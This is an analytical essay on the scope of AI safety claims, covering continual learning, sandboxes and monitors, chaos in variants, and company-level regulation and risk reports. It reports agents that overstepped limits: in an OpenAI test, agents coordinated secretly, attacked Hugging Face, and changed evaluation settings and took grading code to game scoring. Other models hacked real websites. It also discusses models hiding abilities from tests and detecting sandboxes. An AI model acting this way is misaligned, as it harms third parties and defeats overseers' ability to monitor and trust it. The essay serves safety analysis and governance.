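| Misrouted Claude requests | A router sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs | From 5 August 2025, with a peak on 31 August | Anthropic fixed the routing on 4 September and finished the rollout by 18 September |
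| Corrupted Claude output | A wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips | 25 August to 2 September, depending on the model | Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September and added tests for stray characters |
| Faulty choice of words in Claude Haiku 3.5 | New code triggered a hidden bug in a compiler, the software that translates code for the chips | Almost two weeks from late August | Anthropic had a mitigation in place by 12 September |

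The last two faults in the table affected the sampling logic, which chooses each token using probabilities computed with the model's weights. The wrong server setting sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so a user who wrote in English could find Thai or Chinese characters in the answer. The compiler bug affected *top-k* selection, which keeps only the *k* most probable tokens and picks from those.

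The routing fault at first affected about 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*. At that rate, a tester who sent 100 independent requests would have had a 45% chance of missing it. On 29 August Anthropic changed how it spread traffic across its servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests (InfoQ, 2025). About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong server, and their follow-up messages were likely to go to the same one.

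Users complained about the quality of Claude's answers, not about danger, so the Grok incident is the only safety failure among the four. Both accounts also come from the companies that made the mistakes. The causes were still ordinary software faults, and the same kind of routing error could send requests past a safety filter. Testing the stored weights would have detected none of the four faults.

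### How long a system claim lasts

A claim about a serving system can expire quickly because the system has many parts. Suppose six of them, such as the prompt, the router and the filters, each change independently about once a month on average. Something then changes every five days on average, and the exact configuration has only about a 25% chance of lasting a week.

Many of these changes do not affect a given claim. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traces that spring's complaints partly to a new default for how much the model reasons and to a caching change that discarded its earlier reasoning. These changes affected Claude Code and two related products but not the API, the direct connection that programmers use, so a claim could have stayed true of the API while becoming false of Claude Code. It would help if developers named the parts each claim depends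 on. For example, a claim about Fable's biology answers depends on the classifiers and the fallback model. Anthropic updated Fable 5's biology safeguards after release to reduce false alarms, so a refusal rate measured before that update describes an earlier system.

The same weights also run on several hosts. Fable 5.2 is available through Anthropic's platform, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. During the 2025 routing fault, according to *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the share of affected Sonnet 4 requests peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. Anyone who tests a claim on one host needs some reason to think the others behave alike before extending the claim to them.

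Users can also combine a well-protected system with another system. paddo describes a test in which the firm Trajectory Labs spent 74 hours and 6,500 requests trying to get a working software exploit out of Fable 5.1 alone, and failed. It obtained four by using a second, weaker model as well. The test contradicts any claim that people cannot use Fable 5.1 to help make exploits, though it could still be true that Fable 5.1 does not produce them by itself.

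A claim about the system's safeguards does not cover stolen weights, and a thief who took Fable 5.2's weights would also have Mythos 5.2's. Fable's main protections against misuse are outside its weights, so a claim that these protections keep its most dangerous abilities from the public also depends on Anthropic's ability to prevent theft. *Tamper-resistant* safeguards are meant to put some protection into the weights themselves. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) examines one that works by filtering a model's initial training data so that the model learns less about dangerous subjects. O'Keefe's position leaves room for this sort of intervention in the model.

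## A claim about each adapted variant over time

A claim about a serving system assumes that people who use the same configuration on the same day are using the same thing. Memory and learning from users undermine that assumption. An assistant that adapts separately to each of a million users soon has a million variants, and many of them will behave differently again a month later.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrates the problem with an imaginary programming assistant called CodeBot, whose weights change as users accept or reject its work. Before release, testers find that it refuses to write malware. Some users then object, saying that they are security professionals, and many of them are. If training rewards user satisfaction, CodeBot gradually learns to give in when people push back, even though nobody has attacked it. The testers' report has a "half-life" because it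 describes CodeBot less accurately as the learning continues.

Learning can weaken a model's refusals because the same weights hold its safety training and its other skills, and later training can change any of them. It can also have side effects that nobody would think to test for. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a case in which rewarding a model for a "nerdy" conversational style made it mention goblins more often. More worryingly, a medical assistant that learns from empathetic conversations could get worse at reasoning about patients' privacy.

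### State, profile and trajectory

Pacchiardi and colleagues index a system's internal state *z* (its weights, memories and settings) by session *s* (a separate conversation) and turn *t* (one exchange within it). After each turn, an update rule, here called *U*, produces a new state from the old one, the input *x*, the system's output *y* and any feedback *r*, such as a thumbs-down:

*z*(*s*, *t* + 1) = *U*(*z*(*s*, *t*), *x*, *y*, *r*).

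The probability of each answer, *p*(· | *z*(*s*, *t*), *x*), therefore changes with the system's history. For example, an assistant might give a harmful answer to a question about drug doses 0.1% of the time on the first day and 4% after forty sessions with a user who rewards bluntness.

Testers can't do much with the state because it may contain billions of numbers, most of which don't correspond to any recognisable feature of behaviour. The numbers also aren't comparable between systems. Psychologists describe people by their traits rather than by their genes and life histories. Pacchiardi and colleagues likewise propose a *behavioural profile*, *b*(*s*, *t*), a much shorter description of a system's capabilities and propensities, such as its skill at chemistry and its readiness to refuse. The changes in this profile over turns and sessions form the system's trajectory.

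Two variants with identical profiles can pose different risks if only one has a customer's billing records in memory or permission to send email. Pacchiardi and colleagues treat such facts and permissions separately from the profile because no general trait captures them. A claim about a variant therefore also has to state what information the variant has and which tools it can use.

A variant also affects its own later experience. Users react to its answers, and an agent may choose which web page to open next. A fixed list of test questions cannot reproduce this, because the second question stays the same however the variant answers the first.

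### How many variants to test

Pacchiardi and colleagues consider it infeasible to test every variant after every update when general-purpose systems learn separately for each user. Cursor comes close to such testing with Composer, its shared coding model, which it can retrain and test every five hours, or about 34 times a week. Jackson and colleagues write that the company is exploring ways to tailor Composer to particular organisations. Testing a thousand tailored versions on the same schedule would take about 34,000 rounds a week.

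Testing a random sample takes much less work. Suppose a service has 100 million adapted variants, and its developer wants to be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 10,000 are unsafe. If a share *p* of the variants is unsafe, the chance that *n* randomly chosen ones all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*, so the developer has to test about 30,000 variants and find no failures. Drug-safety specialists call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that a drug may have a side effect even if no patient in a trial suffered it, and that 3 divided by the number of patients gives an upper limit on the risk.

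The required sample would be about the same for a billion users, which makes the method attractive to large companies. If each sampled variant gets 300 harmful requests, a round takes 9 million answers, or $90,000 at an assumed one cent per answer. Testing all 100 million variants each round would take 30 billion answers and cost $300 million.

A sample of 30,000 is a minimum, and is enough only if the test detects every unsafe variant. If the test detects only half of them, the developer needs 60,000. A single failure raises the required sample from 30,000 to about 47,000. The rule also applies separately to each subgroup, so the same claim about teenagers' variants would require a sample of 30,000 from teenagers alone.

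Even from a perfect result, users learn little about their own variants. The claim could still be true if almost 10,000 of the 100 million variants were unsafe. If only one were unsafe, a tester would have to examine 95 million to have a 95% chance of finding it.

The result also holds only at the time of the test. If 1 in 50,000 variants becomes unsafe each day, a service that starts with no unsafe variants will have 1 in 10,000 after five days. A developer can therefore claim that the share of unsafe variants was at a certain level on a given date, and renew the claim by testing new samples, but cannot realistically promise that every user's variant is safe.

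Testers should also work on copies with learning switched off. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns that otherwise the system will learn from the tests, and may learn to pass them without becoming safer. Frequent sampling would also reduce users' privacy, because the copies would include their stored memories.

### Sandboxes and monitors

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose mapping in advance what variants can become, which they call *landscape characterisation*, and then forecasting how each deployed variant will change.

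The map would come from a *trajectory elicitation sandbox*, a test environment in which copies of a system go through long series of sessions in parallel. Evaluators can script the inputs, including attacks, simulate users who react to the system's answers, or let the system choose what to do next. After each round, the system learns from feedback as it would in use. At regular intervals, the evaluators pause learning, run ordinary tests to estimate the behavioural profile, and then resume learning.

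For example, evaluators might run 1,000 copies of a medical assistant through 200 simulated sessions each, and test them every 20 sessions. If 30 copies start revealing patients' details, the estimated risk is 3% under those conditions. The ten measurements per copy would also show whether the change was gradual or sudden. However, a system may detect the sandbox and behave differently there.

The same records can train a *predictive monitor*. Each training example pairs a system's state and its next interactions with the profile that the evaluators later measured. The monitor learns to predict the profile from the state and interactions, which doesn't require a detailed understanding of how the system works inside. It might estimate that a variant has a 10% chance of refusing too few dangerous requests within 20 sessions. Its probabilities should be *calibrated*, meaning that about one in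 ten such warnings comes true. The monitor should also flag variants that are becoming hard to predict or that somebody seems to be manipulating.

Pacchiardi and colleagues expect the map to matter more for ordinary use, because it shows how often harmless experience leads to an unsafe profile. They give priority to the monitor against deliberate manipulation, since it could detect that a series of chemistry lessons is moving one variant towards such a profile. The closest example they cite is a statistical model by Bigelow and colleagues that predicts how a language model's behaviour changes as evidence accumulates within a conversation, which is much easier than forecasting a variant over months of use.

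### Small differences that grow

Forecasting works only if similar variants with similar experiences stay similar, but in a chaotic system they diverge. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) notes that Lorenz found this divergence in 1963 in a model of moving air with only three variables. Small differences in starting conditions grow so quickly that weather forecasts have a limited range, however accurate the initial measurements are.

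A small difference *d* between two states of a chaotic system grows to about *d*e^(*λt*) after *t* steps, where *λ* is a positive number called the *Lyapunov exponent*. Suppose the difference between two variants doubles every session, and a monitor can measure a variant's state to within a thousandth of the difference that would matter. The monitor's forecasts fail after about ten sessions, because ten doublings multiply the measurement error by about 1,000. Measuring a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecasts by only about ten more sessions.

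Pacchiardi and colleagues think chaos is plausible at every level of continual learning, but the experiments so far concern text generation. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) made tiny random changes to the numbers that represent a prompt and compared the resulting trajectories. The trajectories separated in sudden jumps but stayed within a bounded region. If learning over months behaved the same way, a monitor might have little warning before a variant changed.

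Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, ran language models in a loop, feeding each model a weighted average of its possible next tokens instead of one chosen token. Depending on the settings, the loop either repeated the same text or became chaotic. Jones then changed only how the computer grouped requests into batches, which slightly alters the rounding. In the smallest model, the text changed in 173 of 192 chaotic loops but in only 7 of 192 repeating ones.

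Jones points out that ordinary generation, in which the context keeps growing, is a different system. The model's weights also stayed fixed during the experiment. It is therefore weak evidence about assistants that learn from their users. But it shows that the same model can be predictable under some settings and chaotic under others, which gives engineers some reason to look for predictable designs.

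A variant that changes chaotically can still be safe. Nobody can forecast the temperature in Paris on a particular day next year, but it will almost certainly stay below 60°C. Similarly, a developer who cannot forecast a variant's exact profile may still be able to show that it will stay within safe limits, which would be enough for most users.

### End states that testing misses

Showing that variants stay within safe limits requires knowing where they can end up, and some of those end states may be unknown. A ball released on hilly ground rolls to the bottom of whichever valley it starts in. In mathematics, such an end state is called an *attractor*. Someone who releases a hundred balls on the same slope learns nothing about the next valley. Pacchiardi and colleagues give the example of a Hopfield network, a neural network that stores several patterns as attractors and settles into one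 depending on where it starts.

An assistant with memory could have several attractors, because what it has stored affects what it retrieves and how it answers. If it notes that a user dislikes safety warnings, it may give fewer of them and treat the user's silence as confirmation. Another user's assistant might start with a slightly different note and settle into giving too many warnings.

For example, Jones proved that a small language model in the feedback loop has two stable repeating cycles under the same settings, one of two steps and one of three. A tester who started the model only from points that lead to the two-step cycle would never see the three-step cycle.

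Longer conversations can settle too. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026), language models debated 20 controversial topics for 20 turns each. When a model debated a copy of itself, numerical representations of its final answers tended to fall in a region of their own. The pattern persisted when both copies had neutral roles and when some debates were rerun with different random seeds. This is encouraging for forecasters, but the study mainly found one broad region per model, so it is better evidence that conversations settle than that one model has many hidden end states.

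When different models debated each other, Claude Haiku strongly influenced its partners, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. This could be a problem for sandboxes in which language models play the users, because simulated users may change the variants in ways that real users might not.

Pacchiardi and colleagues stress that a single example can prove that chaos or another attractor exists, but no number of well-behaved trajectories can rule them out. If 3,000 randomly chosen sandbox runs all end well, the rule of three implies that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 such runs would end badly. This bound does not cover an attacker who deliberately chooses inputs that the sandbox would almost never generate.

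### Making variants easier to test

Pacchiardi and colleagues think these obstacles are avoidable and suggest that developers choose learning methods that testers can follow. A *contractive* update rule brings different states closer together when they receive the same experience. If the gap shrinks by 10% each session, it halves in about seven sessions. Small measurement errors also shrink instead of growing. But a strongly contractive system forgets its earlier experience, and remembering that experience is part of what makes a personal assistant useful.

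They also discuss what a system should seek when it learns by itself. A curious system reaches states that testers might otherwise miss, but it is more sensitive to small differences. A system that tries to avoid surprises is steadier, but may get stuck in an attractor.

*Gated adaptation* stops a system from accumulating experience beyond the period over which forecasts are reliable. A *circuit breaker* pauses or reverses learning when a monitor can no longer track a variant or detects that it is heading into unmapped territory. Gating seems easier to use soon, because a developer who can forecast only ten sessions ahead could reset each variant after ten, whereas a circuit breaker depends on a monitor that can detect its own failures. All of these measures are voluntary, and Pacchiardi and colleagues leave how to mandate them for future work.

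The paper also answers several objections, including that perhaps no general-purpose learning system can avoid chaos and multiple attractors. It accepts that this may be true but argues that only experiments of the kind it proposes could settle the question. That is a good reason to run the experiments, but not to assume in the meantime that a safe design exists.

Another objection is that output filters are enough. Pacchiardi and colleagues reply that a variant may develop abilities or tendencies that a filter misses or detects too late. Their reply is persuasive for subtle help with a cyberattack, but less so for toxic language, which is much the same whatever a variant has learned. They would keep filters for toxic language.

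Developers already explore what a model could become when they fine-tune and attack it before release. Pacchiardi and colleagues agree that this work has a similar aim to theirs, but point out that current tests leave out information about how people use a system. OpenAI's gpt-oss study, for example, looked for the most dangerous version an attacker could make, but did not estimate how often a year of ordinary use would produce a dangerous one.

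Pacchiardi and colleagues also do not think evaluators can simply borrow methods from traditional online learning, in which a system learns a series of well-defined tasks. Testers can recheck such a system after every step, but a general-purpose assistant has too many tasks and variants for that. Some people argue that thorough testing before release is already impossible because users build their own agents on top of models. Pacchiardi and colleagues see no conflict between this argument and their own view, because those agents have trajectories too.

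### The last-mover advantage

Until now, developers have usually been able to do safety work after a model has finished learning. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a 2026 LessWrong post, calls this the "last-mover advantage" and argues that developers lose it when models keep learning in use. The post credits an earlier one by Samuel Knoche, *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, which warned that much alignment research assumes frozen weights.

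Tests before release therefore become less informative. Automated tools can put a new model through thousands of scenarios, but a deployed variant may have months of memories. Testers could write an equally large set of artificial memories, though they would find it much harder to imitate the chains of cause and effect in real ones, where a mistake in March leads to a new habit in April and a disagreement with a colleague in May. The post expresses cautious optimism that ordinary tests will still be good enough if a system stores what it learns as text and can't drift far from the tested version.

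Filtering the training data, the method in *Deep Ignorance*, also becomes less useful when a variant learns in use, because the variant can pick up the missing material later. An attacker who teaches a variant one harmless-looking example at a time is harder to catch than one who submits a whole dataset for fine-tuning, which the company offering the service can scan at once.

Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* adds that a harmful tendency that arises after release does not have to evade most of the tests run before release. It gives Grok's "MechaHitler" posts as an example of a character trait that spread during use. This fits xAI's explanation that Grok had been instructed to match the tone of surrounding posts, which could let one bad post influence the next.

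How much of the last-mover advantage disappears depends on the kind of learning. The LessWrong post describes the risks as much more severe when changes are unbounded and hard to read, as changes to weights usually are. It describes companies as somewhat unlikely to release such systems to the public, although open-source versions could pressure them to do so. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that long contexts and good memory can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. If so, most variants could keep their changes in a form that people can read and delete. Steven Byrnes, quoted in the LessWrong post, thinks inventing whole new fields of knowledge would require changes to the weights.

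The comments on the post do not dispute its main claim. One reader objects that the post leaves out *wireheading*, in which a system takes control of its own reward signal. The reply says that wireheading deserved a mention but is less central, because it could also happen during ordinary training, and a system that learns in use need not have access to its rewards.

The same reader suggests that what an agent chooses to remember may reveal more about its values than its answers do, and be harder to fake. This is plausible for now, but an agent that has information that people are reading its memory could tailor what it writes to them. The reader also hopes that an agent and its overseer could learn together, so that the overseer keeps up with the agent's tricks. Safety work would then continue after release instead of coming before it.

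The post describes a similar possibility, in which a developer gives a model a little extra training in good character every day before putting it back into use. Daily retraining and testing could restore much of the last-mover advantage for one shared model. But if each user had a separate set of changing weights, the developer would have to repeat the work for every variant, every day.

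## A claim about the developing organisation

A claim about the developer does not require testing every variant, because the company remains the same legal person after an update. A developer might claim that it tests every model before release, or that it guards its weights well enough to keep criminal gangs from stealing them.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that statutes on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, should cover the large companies that develop them rather than particular models or uses. They are mainly concerned with a rule's *trigger*, the condition that decides who has to comply, rather than its *substance*, which is what those people have to do. A rule can have a trigger about models and a substance about companies. For example, a law could require any company that has trained one very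 large model to vet all its employees.

### Training compute as a trigger

California's SB 1047, a bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. An amendment added a minimum cost of $100 million. Nobody had shown that models become dangerous at 10²⁶ operations, and most supporters defended the number as a rough proxy for the generation of models after GPT-4.

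Training compute soon looked like a weaker proxy. In the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to reason at length before answering. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at coding and mathematics, although it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. Such models do better with more *inference compute*, the computation they use while answering. An operator can therefore make the same weights more capable by giving them more time to answer, and a trigger based on training compute will not account for the change.

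Training compute is also getting harder to count. When legislators first proposed these thresholds, about 99% of it went into pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from much of the internet. By 2025, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, later stages took perhaps 10 to 20%. Suppose a developer uses 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations on pretraining and later stages make up 20% of the total, which is then 1.125 × 10²⁶. The law covers this model only if it counts the later stages. At the old share of 1%, the total would have been 0.91 × 10²⁶, and the law would not have covered the model either way. Legislators would also have to decide whether to count the computation other models used to generate synthetic training data, and whether to count a run twice if it fails and restarts from a snapshot.

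Models that learn in use make the question harder still, because their training never finishes. If the law counted all the computation used to run such a model, one that took 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train and 10²⁴ a day to run would cross the threshold after 80 days, simply because it was popular. If the law counted none of it, the model could learn a great deal without ever being regulated. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that legislators, perhaps in several states at once, would have to keep answering such questions while the technology changed, though they don't think the questions are unanswerable.

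A law could instead use the dangerous abilities themselves as its trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that developers would then have a reason not to look for those abilities. The worry is realistic, since it also arose under a voluntary policy. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, report that Anthropic's old safety policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could require very costly safeguards or even a pause.

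### Spending as a trigger

Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The figure is illustrative, and legislators could choose to count only spending on computing. They estimate that five to ten American firms produce frontier systems. A high threshold would spare start-ups and let regulators, who have few technical experts, concentrate on those firms. A spending threshold should also need revising less often than a compute threshold, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models.

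A company might try to avoid regulation by dividing its research budget among subsidiaries. Banking regulators already address this tactic by checking whether the same people control the separate firms. Evasion would also be easy to spot because so few companies develop frontier AI.

The proposal's main analogy also comes from banking. A failure in a bank's procedures can turn a safe financial product into a risky one overnight, so regulators supervise the bank. A drug manufacturer usually can't make a batch of pills more dangerous after shipping it, so regulators approve the drug. A hosted AI model is more like the financial product because its developer can change it after release, as Grok's users found when xAI changed a system prompt. Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, similarly argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of misuse depends on which safeguards developers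 put in place and how they test them. Published weights are more like the pills, since the developer can't alter copies people have already downloaded.

Ball and Ramakrishnan are also wary of rules triggered by how people use AI, which can reach far more people than rules for developers. Under HB 1709, a bill that Texas considered in 2025, an employer who advertised a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment, because the platform's algorithm influences who sees the ad.

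### What a covered company would have to do

Ball and Ramakrishnan do not specify what the rules should require, which could range from publishing some information to constant inspection like that of a nuclear plant. But they argue that rules about models alone would miss several dangers. A foreign government might steal an algorithm and use it to train a powerful model of its own. An employee might sabotage a safety system, or the company might quietly abolish the committee meant to prevent such sabotage. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart, for instance if one is a skilled agent with little knowledge of biology and the other is a weak model with dangerous biological knowledge.

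Ball and Ramakrishnan would keep some requirements about models within a regime that covers the whole company. One such requirement could be for a *model spec*, a document in which a developer sets out how its model should behave. A law that demands a spec for each new model has to define "new", which is difficult when a developer can fine-tune an old model or combine it with others. They would instead require the company to have an up-to-date spec for everything it offers the public, and let it decide what counts as a separate model.

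Their approach to dangerous abilities is similar. A covered company would regularly report whether it had found any in the systems it was training, storing or running, and how it had looked for them. Between reports, it would also disclose any major decision likely to bring a large gain in capability or a serious risk, whether or not the decision involved a "new" model. This largely replaces the problem of defining a new model with the problem of judging which decisions are major. But a change that the company wrongly considers minor should still appear in the next regular report.

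They also discuss a hybrid in which the rules apply to a whole company if it trains a single model with more than 10²⁶ operations. This would cover insider threats and stolen algorithms, but compute would still be difficult to count. They consider it a sensible intermediate step.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, took a similar approach. It required a comprehensive assessment of a model that was "notably more capable" than the last model to have had one. One criterion was a fourfold increase in *effective compute*, which counts better algorithms as well as more computation. If a model performs as well as the old one would have with four times the training compute, its effective compute is four times as high. Small increases added up because each model was compared with the last one assessed,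 not the last one released. If each release raised effective compute by half, the third would reach 3.4 times the assessed model's level, and the fourth would pass the threshold at 5.1 times.

The second way was for six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements to accumulate. Anthropic measured this in calendar time because it had no way to measure the improvements themselves. The interval was originally three months. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had once finished testing three days late, and said the longer interval would prevent rushed testing. Testers were also supposed to leave some margin in case a customer fine-tuned the model or a thief improved it in the following months, although Anthropic conceded that these effects were very difficult to estimate.

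In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy. Anthropic (2026) explained that its thresholds were more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that it was high. Laboratory trials could provide better evidence, but they took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the trials finished.

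The policy now relies on Risk Reports, which describe the company's models, its safeguards and its reasons for continuing. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December.

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What prompts an assessment | Four times the effective compute, or six months of accumulated improvements | The calendar: a report every three to six months |
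| What the assessment covers | One model | All publicly deployed models, some internal ones, and the company's own actions |
| Exceptions | A senior officer could order an assessment at any time | A separate analysis for a public model that is significantly more capable, or an internal one that is significantly riskier, than those already analysed |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives each report a coverage date, at most 30 days before publication. An internal model is in scope if Anthropic has determined that it could pose significantly greater risks than earlier reports covered, either from misalignment or from automating research. A model that does large-scale research without human involvement is always in scope. The exceptions in the table show that Anthropic still uses triggers about models, but they are vaguer than before because "significantly more capable"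 has no numerical threshold.

The policy also makes the company's claims apply over a period of time. Anthropic commits either to keep its practices in line with the safeguards it describes or to report noteworthy deviations, generally in the next Risk Report. Under the second option, if Anthropic weakened a safeguard the day after one coverage date and waited for the next regular report, the public might not learn of it for about seven months.

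The August 2026 report shows what a company-wide document can add. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the report described Model 2, an internal model that employees used heavily for coding and generating data, and that Anthropic did not plan to release. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. There would have been no reason to cover Model 2 in a released product's system card. But the report's coverage date was 15 July, so it did not have to cover Opus 5, which Anthropic released later.

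Anthropic also used the report to correct itself. According to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026), the company had left its biological classifiers off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months, and it downgraded a verdict from its February report. A safety claim about the public app could have been true the whole time, because the contractors used a different route to the models.

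### Who checks the company

In both cases the public depended on Anthropic to find and disclose the problem, which is one of Williams and Freund's main criticisms. Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, which they compare to a student grading their own homework. The policy requires an outside review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions. A model counts as highly capable only if it crosses the threshold for automating AI research, for instance by being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic's officers, board or trustees decide whether the redactions are significant.

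Williams and Freund wrote about version 3.0, and later versions have strengthened oversight in one way and weakened it in another. In April 2026, Anthropic allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, to request an outside review. According to Mowshowitz, the trust did not request one for the August report. In July, Anthropic stopped promising fully unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance and promised them to at least 200 employees instead.

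Williams and Freund also regret that the new policy no longer implies that Anthropic will pause development if it can't keep risks acceptable. They think this makes it more likely that the company will deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will weaken their own commitments. They are less alarmed than some critics because they doubted that Anthropic would have paused and because the old policy had an escape clause. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, adds that Anthropic could always revise the policy. Williams and Freund came to see the change more favourably than they had at first, partly because no other frontier company explains its decisions about internal models in such a structured way.

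Outside auditors could make the company's statements more credible. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes rigorous third-party assessment of safety and security practices at leading AI companies, in addition to tests of their models. An auditor with a list of every route to the models could have found the contractor gap by checking whether the classifiers were on for each route. A tester with access to the public app could have missed it even after sending a million dangerous requests.

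Some outsiders already get part of this access. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on an internal critique of the report, some results from monitoring whether AI was speeding up research, and five passages Anthropic had removed from the public version. METR could check some of the reasoning that other readers had to take on trust. But Anthropic chose what to supply, whereas an auditor with a right of access could ask for records the company would prefer to keep private.

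### Harm before release

In July 2026, some AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing their cybersecurity skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. About 700 joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test. OpenAI reported that five agents also ran commands on its own research computers, changed evaluation settings and obtained private grading code.

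The harm came from a test inside the company, so a safety claim about a released product would not have covered it. A claim about the weights might have covered it, if someone had already measured how readily the agents broke rules in large groups. But OpenAI was responsible for isolating and watching the agents, and a company can fail at that with any sufficiently capable model. California's suit against OpenAI, filed in November, concerns these safeguards.

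Mowshowitz describes a related problem at Anthropic. He writes that its models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during an evaluation, that this led to three cases of hacking real websites, and that Anthropic noticed only when the events at OpenAI prompted it to review old records. Anthropic argues in its Risk Report that monitoring would probably catch seriously misaligned behaviour inside the company. Mowshowitz is right to treat the late discovery as evidence against relying on that argument, even if Anthropic has since improved its monitoring. People would look for this sort of evidence only if they were checking a claim about the company's procedures.

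### A dispute over what a company promised

A company can also disagree with outsiders about what its own claim means. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it treated as "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework required safeguards against misaligned behaviour for any model at that level, and that OpenAI had released this one without them. OpenAI denied a breach, saying that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that combined High cyber capability with the ability to act autonomously over long periods. It judged from indirect measures that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. The dispute mattered legally because California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them.

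The Midas Project read OpenAI's promise as requiring the extra safeguards for any model with High cyber capability. OpenAI read it as requiring them only if the model also had long-range autonomy. If a model has High cyber capability but not long-range autonomy, and the company lacks the safeguards, it has broken the promise only under the Midas Project's reading. Testing the model's hacking skills more thoroughly could not settle the dispute, because both sides accepted that the model had High cyber capability. Even under OpenAI's reading, whether the company had kept its promise depended on its own judgement about the model's autonomy. An auditor could have helped most before the release, by making OpenAI choose one reading and state which test results would count as long-range autonomy.

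Companies can also change the promise itself. In May 2026, Anthropic narrowed its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons to models that can substitute for scarce human experts. In July, it specified that its threshold for automated research would not be met if overall AI progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Outside review becomes compulsory only after a model crosses the automated research threshold, so the July change also affects when that review is required.

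Mowshowitz takes such documents "seriously" but not "literally". Mowshowitz expects leading developers to change a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act cautiously with a model that is plainly dangerous but has not technically crossed one. That may be sensible management, but it leaves outsiders with little to hold a company to. Anthropic does publish a list of changes with each version of its document, so outsiders can at least see which promise applied on a given date.

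### Sound companies, flawed models

Even a very careful company will sometimes release a bad model. If its procedures miss a dangerous fault in 1 release out of 100, the chance that at least one of 50 releases has such a fault is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. A company that released new weights every five hours, as Cursor can with Composer, would reach 50 releases in less than eleven days. The claim that its procedures are 99% reliable would still be true, but a test of the faulty version would have been more useful to a hospital that bought it.

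Broad claims about a company are also hard to prove false. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", partly because of recent cybersecurity incidents. Suppose, for illustration, that "very low" means a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe each year and "low" means 1 in 100. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be 99% in the first case and 90% in the second, so a decade of good results would barely help show which estimate was right. Anthropic said it was less confident than before in its assessment of Model 2, because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in capability.

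A company can make such a verdict easier to check by dividing it into parts. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports its conclusion about misalignment with eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Researchers can test this claim by checking whether a model can hide its reasoning or disguise its actions, and Anthropic accepts that many of the other claims would fail if it were false. Mowshowitz objects that the tests might miss abilities that a model hides when it recognises a test. The easiest claims to check are even narrower. For example, a single unscreened exchange would have disproved the claim "Our classifiers screen every exchange with contractors".

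Claims about a developer are most clearly limited when it publishes a model's weights. OpenAI's procedures covered its decision to publish gpt-oss, including the worst-case study its researchers ran beforehand, but they do not bind a stranger who fine-tunes a copy. That person will probably spend far less than $1 billion, so Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger would not cover them either. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that rules for the largest developers may not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and that strict limits on who may possess a model would threaten personal liberty. They admit having no very good answer, though they recommend investing heavily in making critical infrastructure harder to attack.

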